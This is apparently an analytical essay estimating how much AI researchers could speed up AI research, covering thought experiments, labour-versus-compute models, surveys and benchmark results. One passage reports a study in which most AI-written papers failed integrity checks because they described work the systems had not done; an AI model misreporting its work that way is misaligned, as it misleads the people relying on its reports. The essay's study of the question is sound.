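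The step from NormalCorp to AutomatedCorp resembles the step from SlowCorp to NormalCorp because each multiplies working time by 50, enlarges the staff and improves its quality. If the first step yields at least 10 times as much progress, the second should do about the same. Greenblatt and Lifland therefore conclude that automation would speed up algorithmic progress by a factor of at least 10, with a best guess of 20. Someone who expects automation to add little has to either explain why the two steps differ or accept that SlowCorp would do nearly as well as NormalCorp.

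The staff grows 5-fold in the first step and 50-fold in the second. Greenblatt made the second increase larger to allow for worse losses in a bigger workforce. If λ is 0.7 up to 4,000 people and 0.3 beyond, the two increases are worth about the same, since 5^0.7 and 50^0.3 are both a little over 3, so the larger one need not bias the comparison. Speed therefore accounts for most of the gain in labour at each step. One commenter on *Slow corporations as an intuition pump for AI R&D automation* accepted the model but preferred a figure of 10 to 20, because a thousand research groups might have the same 20 insights 50 times over. The reply was that even with λ at 0.4, 50 times the workers are worth only about a fivefold increase in speed, which matters little beside AutomatedCorp's existing 50-fold increase.

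### Where the speed would come from

The figure of 50 is close to an estimate in *AI 2027*, a scenario of rapid AI progress. Not all of that speedup comes from faster thinking. A factor of 3 comes from working day and night, and some of the rest comes from handing easy tasks to weaker, quicker models. By the same accounting, the designers in the example lab could reach their tenfold speed by working nonstop and only a little over three times as fast as a person, hour for hour.

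Running copies faster also takes more chips, which a lab could instead use to run more copies. Greenblatt assumes that a copy running at 50 times human speed occupies about 10 H100s, so AutomatedCorp's 200,000 copies take up 2 million chips, a fifth of what the company has. The same chips could run 10 million copies at human speed. If λ is 0.4, those 10 million would supply about 23 times NormalCorp's research labour, and the 200,000 fast copies about 240 times, so a lab with a free choice would run fewer, faster copies. Greenblatt ignores the fact that chips do somewhat more total work when each copy runs slowly, but they would have to run about 350 times as many slow copies, some 3.5 billion, to match the fast ones.

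At first, a lab may have fewer AI designers, and they may work more slowly, if they can do good research only by thinking at great length about every problem. Greenblatt expects costs to fall quickly after that, and his scenario is set some time after full automation. He observes that with human employees, by contrast, AI companies effectively can't pay more to get people who work much faster.

### Whether a step up helps as much as a step down hurts

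The argument assumes that adding labour helps about as much as removing it hurts, but this kind of symmetry often fails. Greenblatt's own example is wheat, which needs land and water. A farmer who loses 99% of the water loses most of the crop, but one who gets 100 times as much gains hardly anything. Similarly, a company that has already balanced its spending on people and chips may lose a lot from having less labour but gain little from having more.

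He replies that between 2012, when the image-recognition program AlexNet started the present boom, and 2025, the computing power available for AI research grew more than ten-million-fold, far faster than the number of researchers. If research worked only within a narrow range of ratios of researchers to computing power, it should have stalled during that time.

A commenter on *Slow corporations as an intuition pump for AI R&D automation* raised a good objection to this. Research may depend on experiments close in size to the final training run, rather than on total computing power. Those runs grew along with the supply of chips, so the number of such experiments a lab could run may have barely changed. In that case the seven orders of magnitude show very little. The commenter asked whether anyone could have invented reasoning models, or taught models to use tools, by running huge numbers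 of experiments on GPT-2-sized models, which were too weak to learn either.

The reply was that a lab with very fast researchers could aim for a smaller final model. If it planned a training run a thousand times smaller, it could run many more experiments near that size. The smaller run would set the lab back by the equivalent of a little over four years of algorithmic progress, which it would make up in two and a half to five months at 10 to 20 times the present pace. The commenter found this plausible. The plan works only if the smaller model is still large enough for the researchers to learn what they need from it, and that is uncertain.

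Greenblatt concedes two other asymmetries, which suggest that the gain from automation is smaller than the loss in SlowCorp, though not that it is small. First, people lose much of a week to starting up and switching tasks, so cutting a year to a week probably hurts more than extending it to 50 years helps. (He suggests giving SlowCorp two weeks to compensate.) Second, the best few researchers may matter more than the typical one, and SlowCorp loses its best people, whereas AutomatedCorp only brings everyone else up to the level of its best.

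### The slower aliens

Greenblatt and Lifland offer another thought experiment for people who think that more labour stops helping at about today's level. They imagine aliens who think 50 times more slowly than we do, whose best AI researchers are only as good as our median, and who have about as much computing power as we do. These aliens could draw up the same table with their own company in the middle, and their version of AutomatedCorp would look much like our NormalCorp.

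A sceptic among aliens who think more slowly than humans could argue that chips and experiments limit progress, so faster researchers would add little. If we believe that our companies get far more out of their chips than the aliens do, that sceptic is wrong. A human sceptic who makes the same general argument needs to point to a fact about our situation that is not equally true of the aliens' situation. Otherwise, it would be a remarkable coincidence if extra speed stopped helping at just the speed of the human brain.

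A sceptic can point out that our researchers complain about not having enough chips. The aliens presumably wouldn't, since they could hardly write code fast enough to keep their chips busy. So perhaps we do know that we are nearer than the aliens are to the point where more labour stops helping.

This is some evidence, but it doesn't settle much. A shortage of chips shows that more chips would help, but not how much thinking faster would help. The aliens might want more chips too, since with plenty of computing power and little time to think, they could let a program try thousands of designs and keep the best, much as evolution does. Our own labs also compete for researchers, which they would have no reason to do if more labour were nearly worthless.

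As a commenter noticed, automatic search lets a company with too few researchers for its chips partly replace thought with computation. It is less obvious what a company short of chips could do with extra thought instead of running experiments. The natural options are theory and more careful design, but nobody knows how much they would help, because no lab has ever had researchers to spare on that scale.

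### A company out of step with its chips

The most damaging objection to the thought experiment is that SlowCorp would struggle largely because it had inherited methods that other companies developed for a different ratio of people to chips. SlowCorp has 625,000 chips for each researcher, against 2,500 at NormalCorp, and another commenter on *Slow corporations as an intuition pump for AI R&D automation* asked what anyone would do with so many. SlowCorp also couldn't carry out a normal large training run, because those take longer than a week.

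The commenter argued that AI research would look different if it had developed under SlowCorp's conditions. Training runs would spread over far more chips and finish in a day. Programs would do much of the routine tuning that people do now. Methods that improve a model's answers by using more computing power when the model is used would have arrived a year or two earlier. A SlowCorp with these adaptations would still progress more slowly than today's companies, but nobody can say by how much.

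SlowCorp has too little labour, and its methods are unsuitable. AutomatedCorp would have plenty of labour, but it too would start with methods made for a different ratio. It would, however, have plenty of thinking time to replace them. Anyone who feels sure that SlowCorp would be hopeless may be reacting mostly to its unsuitable methods, and that reaction is no reason to expect a large gain from automation.

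Another commenter pointed out that half a billion chips running for a week can't do everything that 200,000 can do in 50 years, because a training run doesn't finish ten times sooner with ten times the chips. The commenter imagined a different SlowCorp, with 200,000 chips running for 50 years and people who each worked only 200 hours in that time, about four hours a year, and thought it would probably achieve a lot more than the original, though still much less than AutomatedCorp. Greenblatt had asked readers to ignore such effects, and suggested picturing SlowCorp with 10 million chips that each run 50 times as fast. The commenter agreed in principle but could not ignore the intuition.

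These objections seriously weaken the figure of 10, which rests on a guess about how badly SlowCorp would do, but they weaken the direction of the argument less. The commenter who objected to SlowCorp's methods still expected a company with suitable methods to be slower than today's companies, though by an unknown margin.

### Steps that take calendar time

Some steps in research take just as long however fast the researcher thinks. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* notes that researchers often wait days for an experiment to finish, and the *International AI Safety Report 2026* adds that it can take a long time to learn whether a change to an algorithm improved the model. People also cause delays. *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (2026) models the delay before an improvement in AI makes research more productive, and lists human review and secure places to run code among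 the things that can hold research back as its pace rises. If managers must approve every large experiment, designers who finish their proposals ten times sooner will mostly wait longer for approval.

Suppose each round of research takes five days of thinking and coding, then two days of waiting for a result. A researcher who thinks and codes ten times as fast as a human finishes the round in 2.5 days instead of seven, which is 2.8 times as fast. At 50 times human speed, the round takes 2.1 days, which is 3.3 times as fast. No researcher can finish it in less than two days, because the wait stays the same. Hiring more people does not shorten the round. It only lets the lab run more rounds in parallel, if it has enough chips.

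Fast researchers can still work during those two days, however. An AI designer at ten times human speed would get 20 days of working time, enough to study earlier results closely or to prepare for each way the experiment might turn out. One commenter on *Slow corporations as an intuition pump for AI R&D automation* thought the most natural way to picture an automated lab was as one with more people who can think for longer between experiments, but suspected that the returns to thinking longer about an experiment diminish steeply. That seems likely for a simple test of one setting, but less likely for an expensive run that a lab can afford only once.

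Designers can also shorten the wait for experiments. In interviews for Forethought's *Could Advanced AI Accelerate the Pace of AI Progress?*, AI researchers suggested that abundant AI labour could catch subtle bugs, watch experiments continuously and stop unpromising ones early, or get answers from smaller experiments. Some expected little gain from this. Their estimates of the overall pace of AI progress ranged from 2 to 20 times today's, and they stressed their uncertainty.

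### How much speed is worth to the example lab

Greenblatt and Lifland have a strong argument against believing both that slower staff would cripple today's labs and that faster staff would barely help them. Anyone who believes both has to explain what is special about the present mix of people and chips. The argument is much weaker as a way to measure the effect of speed, because nobody has observed SlowCorp and the figures of 10 and 20 are guesses by people who have thought a lot about the subject.

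The scenario also makes favorable assumptions about the AI designers. They match the best human researchers, and Greenblatt assumes they have overcome the problem of copies being too similar. He allows that the first systems to automate the work might be less flexible than people and worse at noticing patterns, but make up for it with speed and knowledge. His AutomatedCorp can also train a model roughly as capable as GPT-4, OpenAI's leading model of 2023, on 100 chips in a week, so many experiments require little compute.

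AutomatedCorp has about 160 times NormalCorp's research labour, because its researchers are 50 times as fast and there are a little over 3 times as many of them. They are also better researchers. The estimated speed-up of only 10 to 20 times therefore implies that scarce chips and slow experiments cancel most of this advantage. If every tenfold increase in labour speeds up progress by the same factor, making researchers ten times as fast speeds it up by a factor of about 3 or 4. That is slightly too high for speed alone, because some of AutomatedCorp's gain comes from better researchers.

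If these guesses are right, the example lab would progress perhaps three times as fast with 10,000 AI designers working at ten times human speed as with 10,000 equally good people. This speedup is far smaller than the tenfold advantage in labour, but the lab could not get it by hiring. It could nearly disappear if almost all the time in AI research turned out to be spent waiting.

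## How much it helps to judge better than any human

The AI designers described so far think ten times as fast as the lab's staff but are no better at research. If they were also better than the best human researchers, the comparison with hiring could change a great deal, because hiring more people can't get a lab anyone better than the best human. How much it changes depends on how much ability matters in AI research, and informed estimates of that differ by large factors.

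### Two kinds of ability

A more able researcher may do the same work with less labour, for example by writing code in an afternoon that would take a colleague two days. They may also learn more from each experiment, which takes research judgement. *You can't skip exploration*, an essay on research and technological progress, describes this judgement as "a learned feel for value of information". The value of information is roughly how much a result would improve the researcher's later decisions.

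If a lab's researchers are already fast, the two abilities help it by very different amounts. For example, a project might take 20 of the seven-day rounds described earlier, each with five days of work and two of waiting.

| | Person | AI designer at ten times human speed |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary ability | 140 days | 50 days |
| Half the labour in each round | 90 days | 45 days |
| Half as many rounds | 70 days | 25 days |

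A person gains a lot from halving either the labour or the number of rounds. The fast designer saves only five days by halving the labour but 25 days by halving the number of rounds. Reducing labour has the same effect as working faster, so the same waits limit its benefit. Needing fewer experiments is more like having extra chips. So if a superhuman designer is much more useful than a fast, ordinary one, most of the difference has to come from better judgement.

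### The case that ability soon stops mattering

The best-known argument against a large gain from greater ability is *The Implausibility of Intelligence Explosion*, a November 2017 essay by François Chollet, the AI researcher who created Keras. In a summary quoted in Crivello's *Heroes on the Shoulders of Giants*, Chollet describes the brain as one part of a system that also includes a body, an environment, other people and a culture. He thinks that the environment, rather than the brain, currently limits what human intelligence can do, and that most of this intelligence sits outside our heads, in our civilisation. If he is right, a better brain in the same surroundings would achieve fairly little. In an AI Podcast interview, *Scientific Progress is Not Exponential*, he accepts that people can speed up any kind of problem-solving, but adds that improving one part of a system turns another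 part into the bottleneck.

A superhuman designer in the example lab would have the same chips, data and published papers as everyone else, but the bottleneck argument implies only that the gain is finite. The size of the gain depends on how soon the next bottleneck appears, and we can't work that out from Chollet's general point about systems.

Chollet argued in his essay that people of extraordinary intelligence don't achieve correspondingly extraordinary things. The computer scientist Scott Aaronson replied by naming von Neumann, Newton and Einstein. Three examples don't show that great ability reliably leads to great achievement, and Chollet may well be right about the typical very clever person. But the exceptions matter more to an AI lab, because a lab that could copy any researcher 10,000 times would not choose a typical one. Aaronson also dismissed Chollet's appeal to the "no free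 lunch" theorem, which says that no method beats blind search on randomly chosen problems. AI research isn't a randomly chosen problem, since researchers can learn something about large training runs from small ones, and a good researcher can exploit that.

Another sceptical argument draws on Anthropic's description of AI research, in which ideas as important as the Transformer, the network design behind today's language models, come years apart. Most of the progress in between comes from making something bigger, seeing what breaks and fixing it. Anthropic uses this to argue that Claude could speed up research a great deal without ever acquiring good judgement. That may be true, but it weakens the case for a *superhuman* designer. If progress mostly takes diligence, 10,000 diligent people can make it too, and the AI designers' remaining advantages are speed and price.

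Suppose one idea in 20 works, and each idea takes one experiment to test. A lab that picks ideas at random needs an average of 20 experiments for each success. A designer who can spot half of the failures in advance, without rejecting any ideas that work, needs 10.5. Spotting nine-tenths of the failures cuts this to 2.9, and perfect judgement cuts it to one. Perfect judgement makes experiments 20 times as productive in this case, but only twice as productive in a field where half of all ideas work.

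There is a limit to how much choosing well can help, as the sceptic says, but that limit is highest where research is most like blind trial and error. It also applies only to choosing among existing ideas, and a designer with better ideas gains more from each success.

All this assumes that a researcher can tell failures from successes in advance. A contest between AI models suggests that this is possible to some extent. The company Prime Intellect had several models try to train NanoGPT in as few steps as possible, starting from 3,290 steps. The human record was 2,600. Anthropic's Fable 5 and Opus 5 did much better than the other models. They differed from the rest in which experiments they chose, how carefully they ran them and how they interpreted noisy results. If ability hardly mattered in this sort of work, the models should have finished close together. But the winning runs combined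 methods similar to ones already in the literature, so the contest is not evidence about ability far beyond the human range.

### Discoveries that only some minds find easy

A critic of Tom Davidson's models of AI progress has argued the opposite, using the example of a clever person who could memorise and understand the entire internet. This person would be unlike any human researcher or group of researchers, because no member of a group would know all the relevant facts. Many discoveries that the rest of us find almost impossible might look easy to such a person. The same could happen again each time a lab built a model more intelligent than every mind before it.

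If this is right, the historical decline in research productivity is a poor guide to how much a superhuman designer would speed up research. Thorstad's comparison with fishing assumes that the remaining fish are hard for everybody to catch, but the critic in effect replies that this depends on who is fishing. The decline shows how quickly humans use up the ideas within their reach, and it is little evidence about ideas they could never have reached.

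The critic also thinks ability matters more in fields that rely more on understanding and less on search. Machine learning currently relies less on understanding than the other hard sciences do, but superhuman researchers might change that, for instance by working out what happens inside a trained network. One exceptional researcher could then contribute more than any number of ordinary ones.

I find the argument plausible in principle but hard to test. Current models have read far more than any person, yet they produced no fundamentally new method in the NanoGPT contest. Reading is not the same as understanding, though, and the mathematical proofs of 2026 suggest that a model can sometimes supply steps that specialists had missed for generations. But people had chosen those problems and stated them exactly, which matters a good deal in the comparisons below.

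### How much human researchers differ

One way to estimate the benefit of better judgement is to compare human researchers. The physicist William Shockley studied how many papers the staff of research laboratories published and found very large gaps between people. In 1957 he proposed that the gaps arise because producing a paper takes several abilities, such as finding a good problem, recognising a worthwhile result and making use of criticism, and their effects multiply. A person who is 50% better than a colleague at each of eight such abilities would produce about 25 times as much. By the same reasoning, being very bad at one ability would lower a researcher's whole output, even if they were good at the others. However, papers are a poor measure of progress, and a productive author may owe a lot to assistants and equipment.

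Kinniment, Lajko and colleagues at METR collected data closer to AI research. They gave 61 experts seven open-ended machine-learning engineering tasks, with eight hours for each attempt. Of the 71 attempts, 18% scored zero and 24% matched or beat strong reference solutions. That is a wide spread for experts, but most of them made only one attempt, so much of the spread could come from a bad day or an unfamiliar task.

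The figures that matter most to forecasts come from a survey. *AI 2027* asked researchers at AI labs how much it would help to replace median staff with the best. According to their answers, a lab made up entirely of top researchers would be about 6.25 times as productive as one made up entirely of median researchers. Replacing the staff of an actual lab would multiply its productivity by about 2.5, because it already has some of the best people.

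The smaller figure applies to the example lab because it starts with an ordinary mixture of staff. If the survey is right, designers who only match the best humans would be worth about 2.5 times as much as the same number of workers like today's. These figures are opinions about a hypothetical lab, and the people surveyed may be inclined to think that excellence matters, though they are better placed to guess than most.

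### Davidson's gain per step

Davidson uses figures like these to estimate how much each improvement in the models would speed up research. He asks how many average researchers would match the pace of someone slightly better than average, because perhaps no number of them could match a genius.

In his illustration, raising researchers' productivity by one standard deviation speeds up progress by a factor of 1.5, as much as tripling their number would (a parallelization exponent of about 0.37). He then assumes that each further standard deviation multiplies the pace by another 1.5. Two standard deviations give a factor of 2.25, four give about 5, and between five and six give 10.

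With a constant exponent, the formula equates that tenfold gain with having a staff about 500 times as large. Davidson doesn't believe that 500 times as many average people would really produce that gain. His model unrealistically assumes that ability converts into extra copies and that extra copies help without limit, and he hopes that the two errors roughly cancel. They would cancel if greater ability keeps helping without limit, which is the point in dispute.

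To connect this with AI, Davidson measures a model's capability by its effective training compute, meaning the computing power used to train it, adjusted for better methods. His median assumption is that ten times as much effective training compute makes research go 4 times as fast. He checked this using the survey's 6.25 and Ryan Greenblatt's estimate of how much effective compute separates a weaker human expert from a stronger one, and got only 2.2 times. He concluded that he may have given too much weight to ability.

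The difference between 4 and 2.2 compounds. After three tenfold increases in effective compute, research would go 64 times as fast if each increase multiplied its speed by 4, and about 11 times as fast if each multiplied it by 2.2.

The figure of 2.2 may be too low, for two reasons. Greenblatt assumed that some of the extra compute would go into running more copies or faster ones, so using all of it to raise ability should bring a larger gain. Combined with Davidson's other assumptions, 2.2 also implies that doubling a model's effective training compute would help research less than running twice as many copies of the old model, which Davidson thinks is wrong.

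Neither figure is much evidence about superhuman designers, because both come from comparisons among humans. In Davidson's illustration, a researcher worth a factor of 10 is 5.7 standard deviations above the average. If ability followed a bell curve, about one person in 150 million would be that good, or some 50 people alive today. The chain of equal steps therefore extends beyond the range of any data before it reaches even a tenfold gain.

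Beyond that range, the steps could grow or shrink. Davidson accepts that they might grow, because the world's best researcher has no competition for discoveries that only the best can make. He suggests comparing the tenth-best researcher with the best, instead of the median with the best, to see whether the gap widens near the top. The steps could also shrink, because a researcher who already chooses well has fewer bad experiments left to avoid. A forecast that relies on several equal steps in a row is a guess, because equal steps are a convenient assumption between these two possibilities.

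### Tests with a fixed score

Direct comparisons between AI systems and people don't require this extrapolation, at least up to the level current models have reached. The largest gaps between the two are on tasks where a program can score each attempt.

Anthropic gives each model it releases some code that trains a small AI system and asks for the fastest version that still passes the same correctness checks. In May 2025, Claude Opus 4 made the code about 3 times as fast on average. By April 2026, Claude Mythos Preview made it about 52 times as fast. A skilled human needs four to eight hours to make it 4 times as fast. Anthropic warns that the gain depends heavily on how much the starting code can be improved, and that it doesn't represent a speed-up of real training. Each attempt is also easy to run and time, so a model can do well by making many attempts, without choosing its experiments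 especially wisely.

Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) set up a broader contest in *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*. AI researchers running on Claude Opus 4.8 tried to train small language models out of ten kinds of bad behaviour, including deception, flattery and compliance with harmful requests. For each kind, five AI researchers worked in parallel for up to 48 hours, reading the literature, proposing training methods and seeing each other's results. Each method got about 30 minutes of training on one chip and was scored on how much of the gap to perfect behaviour it closed on several tests. Methods that damaged the model's general abilities did not count.

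Twenty-eight human researchers, who had worked in AI safety for an average of 2.5 years, submitted 30 ideas for seven of the ten problems, with up to eight hours for each idea. The best AI method beat the best human idea on all seven problems, and took 6.4 hours on average to do so. An AI researcher cost about $4 an hour to run, and the humans were paid $150.

The contest gave the AI advantages other than judgement. The humans never saw a result, so they couldn't revise their ideas. There were also only about four human ideas per problem, while the AI's score was the best of roughly 150 attempts. If every idea had been equally promising, the best one on a problem would have come from the AI 97% of the time, and the AI would have won on all seven problems about five times in six. Rather than treating the result as a direct comparison, Chen and colleagues read it as evidence that AI can supply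 promising methods on a scale that people can't match.

A second experiment in the same paper bears more directly on judgement. Chen and colleagues started 30 runs from a human idea and let the AI choose its own direction in another 30. The two sets did about equally well, so human direction added no measurable benefit, at least where an AI can try so many methods that a poor start matters little. The AI's own choices were conventional. When the problem was flattery, 98% of its methods used the same basic approach, which was already established in the literature.

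*TasteVal* (Sherburn, 2026) measures judgement most directly. An AI model designs experiments on a given problem and interprets the results, while a separate program writes the code. Every model uses the same program, which removes most of the advantage of being a good programmer. The work stops after 40 hours of computing on an H100 chip or 120 hours of elapsed time. Sherburn counts a researcher who reaches an expert's score with half the computing as having twice the expert's judgement.

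Twenty-four human experts worked on eight tasks, with at least two on each, and the models were compared with the best human attempt at each task. Claude Opus 5.5, the best of 20 models, needed 2.3 times less computing than the best human attempt, and its attempts cost about a thirtieth as much as the average human attempt. The 95% confidence interval runs from 1.15 to 4.37, so the model's lead may be slight or very large. With an average of three experts per task, the best human attempt was also well below the best in the world.

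Sherburn estimates that frontier models' judgement, measured this way, has doubled about every three months since December 2025, compared with every 14 months before. Final scores have kept doubling every 14.6 months. The two measures probably differ because scores rise slowly late in a project, so a slightly better score counts as a large saving in computing. The three-month figure therefore seems a weak basis for forecasting judgement a year from now.

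### The next step in an investigation

Anthropic has also compared Claude's decisions with those its researchers made in real work. It collected 129 moments when a researcher had taken a detour, showed various models the work up to that point, and asked each for a next step. A separate copy of Claude, given the session's outcome, then chose between the model's suggestion and what the researcher had done. It chose the suggestion from Claude Opus 4.5 (November 2025) 51% of the time and the one from Mythos Preview (April 2026) 64% of the time.

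The test used moments where the human had gone wrong, so a score above 50% doesn't mean that Claude has better judgement than the researchers. When Anthropic repeated the test on 127 moments where the human's next move had been strong, the judge preferred the models' moves only about 20% of the time. If both rates held generally, the judge would prefer Claude's moves more than half the time over a whole project only if more than two-thirds of the researchers' decisions were poor.

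Even so, a second opinion that is better at the bad moments is useful if someone can tell which moments those are. The rise from 51% to 64% in five months is probably more important, since all the models were tested on the same moments.

### Research without a fixed score

*Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) reports the most discouraging result for AI judgement. An agent running on Claude Opus 4.8 was given the central questions of two unpublished papers that human researchers had submitted to NeurIPS, a leading AI conference. One question was about the personas that language models adopt, and the other was about how to detect when a table of data no longer resembles the data a model was built for. For each question, the agent had six days, $3,000 for running the model and a further budget for chips. An author of the original paper then reviewed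 the result. Because the human answers weren't public, the agent couldn't have memorised them or looked them up.

The reviewers rejected both agents' papers, scoring them 2 and 1 out of 6. The agents did all the engineering themselves and ran hundreds of experiments. Their first hypotheses resembled the authors' own early ideas, but they abandoned these after small, weak tests. One agent had planned about 42 hours of exploration but settled on a method after five hours. The other tried a few ways of detecting the change in the data, failed, and wrote a paper arguing that no such signal existed, a step its reviewer, Viet Nguyen, called "a huge leap".

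The agents also sent their drafts to AI reviewers, which pointed out many of the faults that the humans later found. The agents responded mostly by adding caveats and narrowing their claims. Neither abandoned its approach and started again, and both stopped with more than half of their model budget unspent. This fits well with Shockley's idea that abilities multiply. An agent can be excellent at coding and reading and still produce little of value if it can't recognise a worthwhile result or make use of criticism.

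Two papers are a very small sample, and the reviewers knew that an AI had written them. Several members of the team had also said publicly that runaway self-improvement is unlikely soon, which Kirgis and colleagues list as a possible bias. To check whether the software around the model had caused the failures, they repeated one project with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in OpenAI's own agent software. This agent found and used real-world data, which the first agent had mostly not done, but most of the same failures recurred. The team could not fairly test Fable 5, because Anthropic had deliberately limited its ability to do frontier AI research.

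### Whether the advantage stops at well-specified tasks

AI's advantage is largest when someone else has set the goal and a machine can score the result. In another example, Anthropic reports that its agents closed 97% of a performance gap in a study of how weak models can supervise strong ones, where two human researchers had closed 23% in about a week. The humans had chosen the problem and written the scoring rules, and the agents' method did not transfer cleanly to production-scale models.

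TasteVal suggests that the advantage now extends somewhat further, to designing experiments on a problem that a person has set. Models have done less well at choosing the problem and knowing when an answer is good enough. *TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) tested whether models could pick the better of two AI safety proposals. Fable 5 agreed with experienced researchers on 60% of 92 pairs, compared with an estimated 77% for other human researchers and 50% for guessing. *IdeaTaste* (Zhong, Xu and colleagues, 2026) compared research proposals that six models wrote from the literature available in 2025 with what people published in 2026. The models matched the human researchers' broad directions but fell far behind on concrete approaches.

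These tests can't detect superhuman judgement, however, because they reward agreement with humans. A designer would lose marks on TASTE for correctly preferring a proposal most people disliked, and on IdeaTaste for thinking of something nobody published in 2026. The tests can show that a model's judgement differs from ours, but with current models the difference is more likely to be a weakness than an insight.

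A test in political science had the same problem. *Can AI Out-Research My PhD Advisor?* (Hall and Myers, 2026) compared AI research proposals with condensed versions of papers by the political economist Jim Snyder. Graders who didn't know which was which judged the research design and the importance of the question separately. According to Yang (2026), in *测试揭示 AI 科研能力分化* ("Test reveals a split in AI research ability"), OpenAI's Astra 6.2 won 93% of the comparisons on design, but no OpenAI model won more than half on importance. Only Anthropic's Fable 5.1 clearly beat Snyder on importance. The human graders did not consistently agree on which questions were good, so Hall and Myers wonder whether "quality" in this field is a stable enough target for anyone to be superhuman at. AI research has less of this problem, because if a method makes training cheaper, that will eventually be clear from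 using it, whatever the graders thought.

Newer models are still weak at open-ended work. Inc. Russia reports that researchers at Carnegie Mellon University gave nine systems, including GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5, 15 open problems in fields such as plasma physics and quantum computing. Of the 135 resulting papers, 114 failed a check of scientific integrity, mostly because they described work that the system had not done. GPT-6 Astra had the most passes, with 11 of its 15 papers, but it was also the judge, and human scientists agreed with its view of scientific quality only about two-thirds of the time. Opus 5.5, which did best on experimental judgement in TasteVal, had only 4 of its 15 papers pass.

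In a larger experiment, agents from 35 laboratories produced 936 studies in 12 weeks. iXBT's *Почти тысяча ИИ-агентов за 3 месяца создала научное сообщество с собственным журналом* (2026) ("Almost a thousand AI agents create a scientific community with its own journal in 3 months") reports that in a blind comparison, the agents' papers scored 9.0 out of 10 for experimental rigour and 7.1 for novelty, while recent human papers scored 7.0 and 7.5. Two AI judges gave these scores, and the gap in novelty is small. People also set the general directions of research, and the agents often chose familiar topics and small variations on existing tests.

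Anthropic suggests that judgement may be another ability that AI systems lack at first and later acquire, as happened with explaining jokes. One obstacle is that training works best when answers can be graded. Kirgis and colleagues point out that an AI reviewer able to recognise good research could do the grading. Their reviewer rejected both of the bad papers it judged, but it never judged a good one, so it may reject every paper.

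For the example lab, a factor of 2 to 3 is a defensible estimate of what better judgement adds on problems that people have already chosen. The survey's figure of 2.5 is for designers who match the best humans in every respect, while TasteVal's 2.3 is for a model that beats a few experts at running experiments on a given problem, so the closeness of the two figures is partly luck. Larger factors require judgement well beyond the human range, for which there are arguments but no measurements. A factor of 2.3 on experiments makes the whole lab 2.3 times as fast only if nothing else limits its speed.

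## What waits for computing power and experiments

Neither hiring people nor running AI designers gives the example lab more chips, so if experiments limit its progress, neither will speed it up much. This is the most serious reason to doubt that a superhuman designer would speed up research much more than a larger staff, because it holds even if the designer is brilliant and good ideas are plentiful. METR (2026) describes experiment compute as a substantial share of the cost of frontier AI research. How much the chip shortage slows a lab depends on how well its researchers can substitute thinking for computing power.

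### Thought in place of chips

Economists measure how easily a lab can substitute computing power for researchers with the elasticity of substitution, σ (sigma). If researchers become 1% more expensive relative to computing power, a lab that wants the same amount of research at the lowest cost will raise its computing power per researcher by σ percent. If σ is 0, the lab needs the two in fixed proportions, like left and right shoes, and adding only one of them produces no more research. If σ is very large, the lab can swap one for the other almost freely.

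The standard formula keeps σ the same at every ratio of labour to compute. With equal weights on the two, it is

speed-up = (½L^ρ + ½K^ρ)^(1/ρ), where ρ = (σ − 1)/σ

L is effective research labour and K is experiment compute, both as multiples of today's levels. The formula raises each to the power ρ, averages the results, and raises that average to the power 1/ρ. When σ is 1, ρ is 0 and the formula is undefined, but as σ approaches 1, the result approaches the square root of L × K.

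In the example lab, K stays at 1. With the parallelization exponent λ at 0.4, hiring raises L to 2.5 and the AI designers raise it to 25, before counting any advantage in judgement. The last column assumes the designers also choose experiments twice as well.

| σ | Hired staff | AI designers | Limit with endless labour | AI designers who choose twice as well |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1.4 | 1.9 | 2 | 3.7 |
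| 0.8 | 1.5 | 3.7 | 16 | 5.8 |
| 1 | 1.6 | 5.0 | none | 7.1 |
| 2 | 1.7 | 9.0 | none | 10.3 |

These speed-ups illustrate what each value of σ would imply. The calculations use unrounded labour figures of 2.51 and 25.1 and assume equal weights.

The top row shows the sceptic's case. The AI designers supply ten times as much labour as the hired staff, but the lab goes only about a third faster with them than with the staff. At σ = 0.5 the formula becomes Amdahl's law with half the work sped up, as if the lab spent half its time thinking and half waiting for results. Even infinitely fast thinking would eliminate only the thinking time, so the lab can at most double its pace. This limit also depends on the weights. If compute had a weight of a quarter instead of a half, the lab could at most quadruple its pace.

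In the bottom row, the AI designers are more than five times as good as hiring, but hired staff give nearly the same speed-up in every row. A lab that had only hired people would therefore have little idea which row described it, and its experience would be a poor guide to how much AI designers could help.

The last column shows a problem for the sceptic's argument: the more experiments limit the pace of research, the more a lab gains from someone who is better at choosing them. A designer who learns as much from one experiment as the present staff learn from two in effect doubles the lab's compute, so K goes from 1 to 2. At σ = 0.5, this raises the speed-up from 1.9 to 3.7, whereas doubling the labour again would raise it only from 1.92 to 1.96. At σ = 2, the same improvement in judgement adds just 14%.

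The table does not count the chips needed to run the AI designers. Cunningham and colleagues treat this inference compute as an input separate from experiment compute, but a lab may have to take chips from experiments to run the designers. If the designers used a fifth of the chips now running experiments, the same share as in Greenblatt's imaginary AutomatedCorp, their speed-up at σ = 0.5 would fall from 1.9 to about 1.6, compared with 1.4 from hiring, which uses no chips.

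### What AI researchers expected

In March 2024, Forethought asked five current or former researchers at leading AI companies almost exactly this question. They were to imagine a company that replaced each employee with 30 equally able copies who thought 30 times as fast. The company had enough extra chips to run the copies, and its other computing power kept growing at the usual rate. The researchers estimated how much faster a past project would have gone, how soon several years' worth of ordinary AI progress would arrive, and how much particular improvements would speed up experiments.

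The table converts their answers into multiples of the normal pace.

| Researcher | A past project | AI progress overall | Experiments without bugs | Smaller experiments |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.5 | 1.5 to 3 | 1.3 | 1.05 |
| 2 | 2 to 10 | 3.3 | 1.5 to 2 | more than from fixing bugs |
| 3 | 8 to 11, perhaps far more | 20 | 2 to 5 | 10 |
| 4 | 10 | 2.5 to 10 | 2 to 5 | "massively" faster |
| 5 | no figure | 3 to 10 | 1.05 | 1.15 to 1.2 |

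Most of the five researchers said the main constraint was how long experiments take to run. One said a backlog of experiments was already waiting for chips. Even so, nobody thought the copies would be nearly useless. Forethought's summary range of 2 to 20 leaves out the lowest answer, the first researcher's 1.5 for the next three years of progress.

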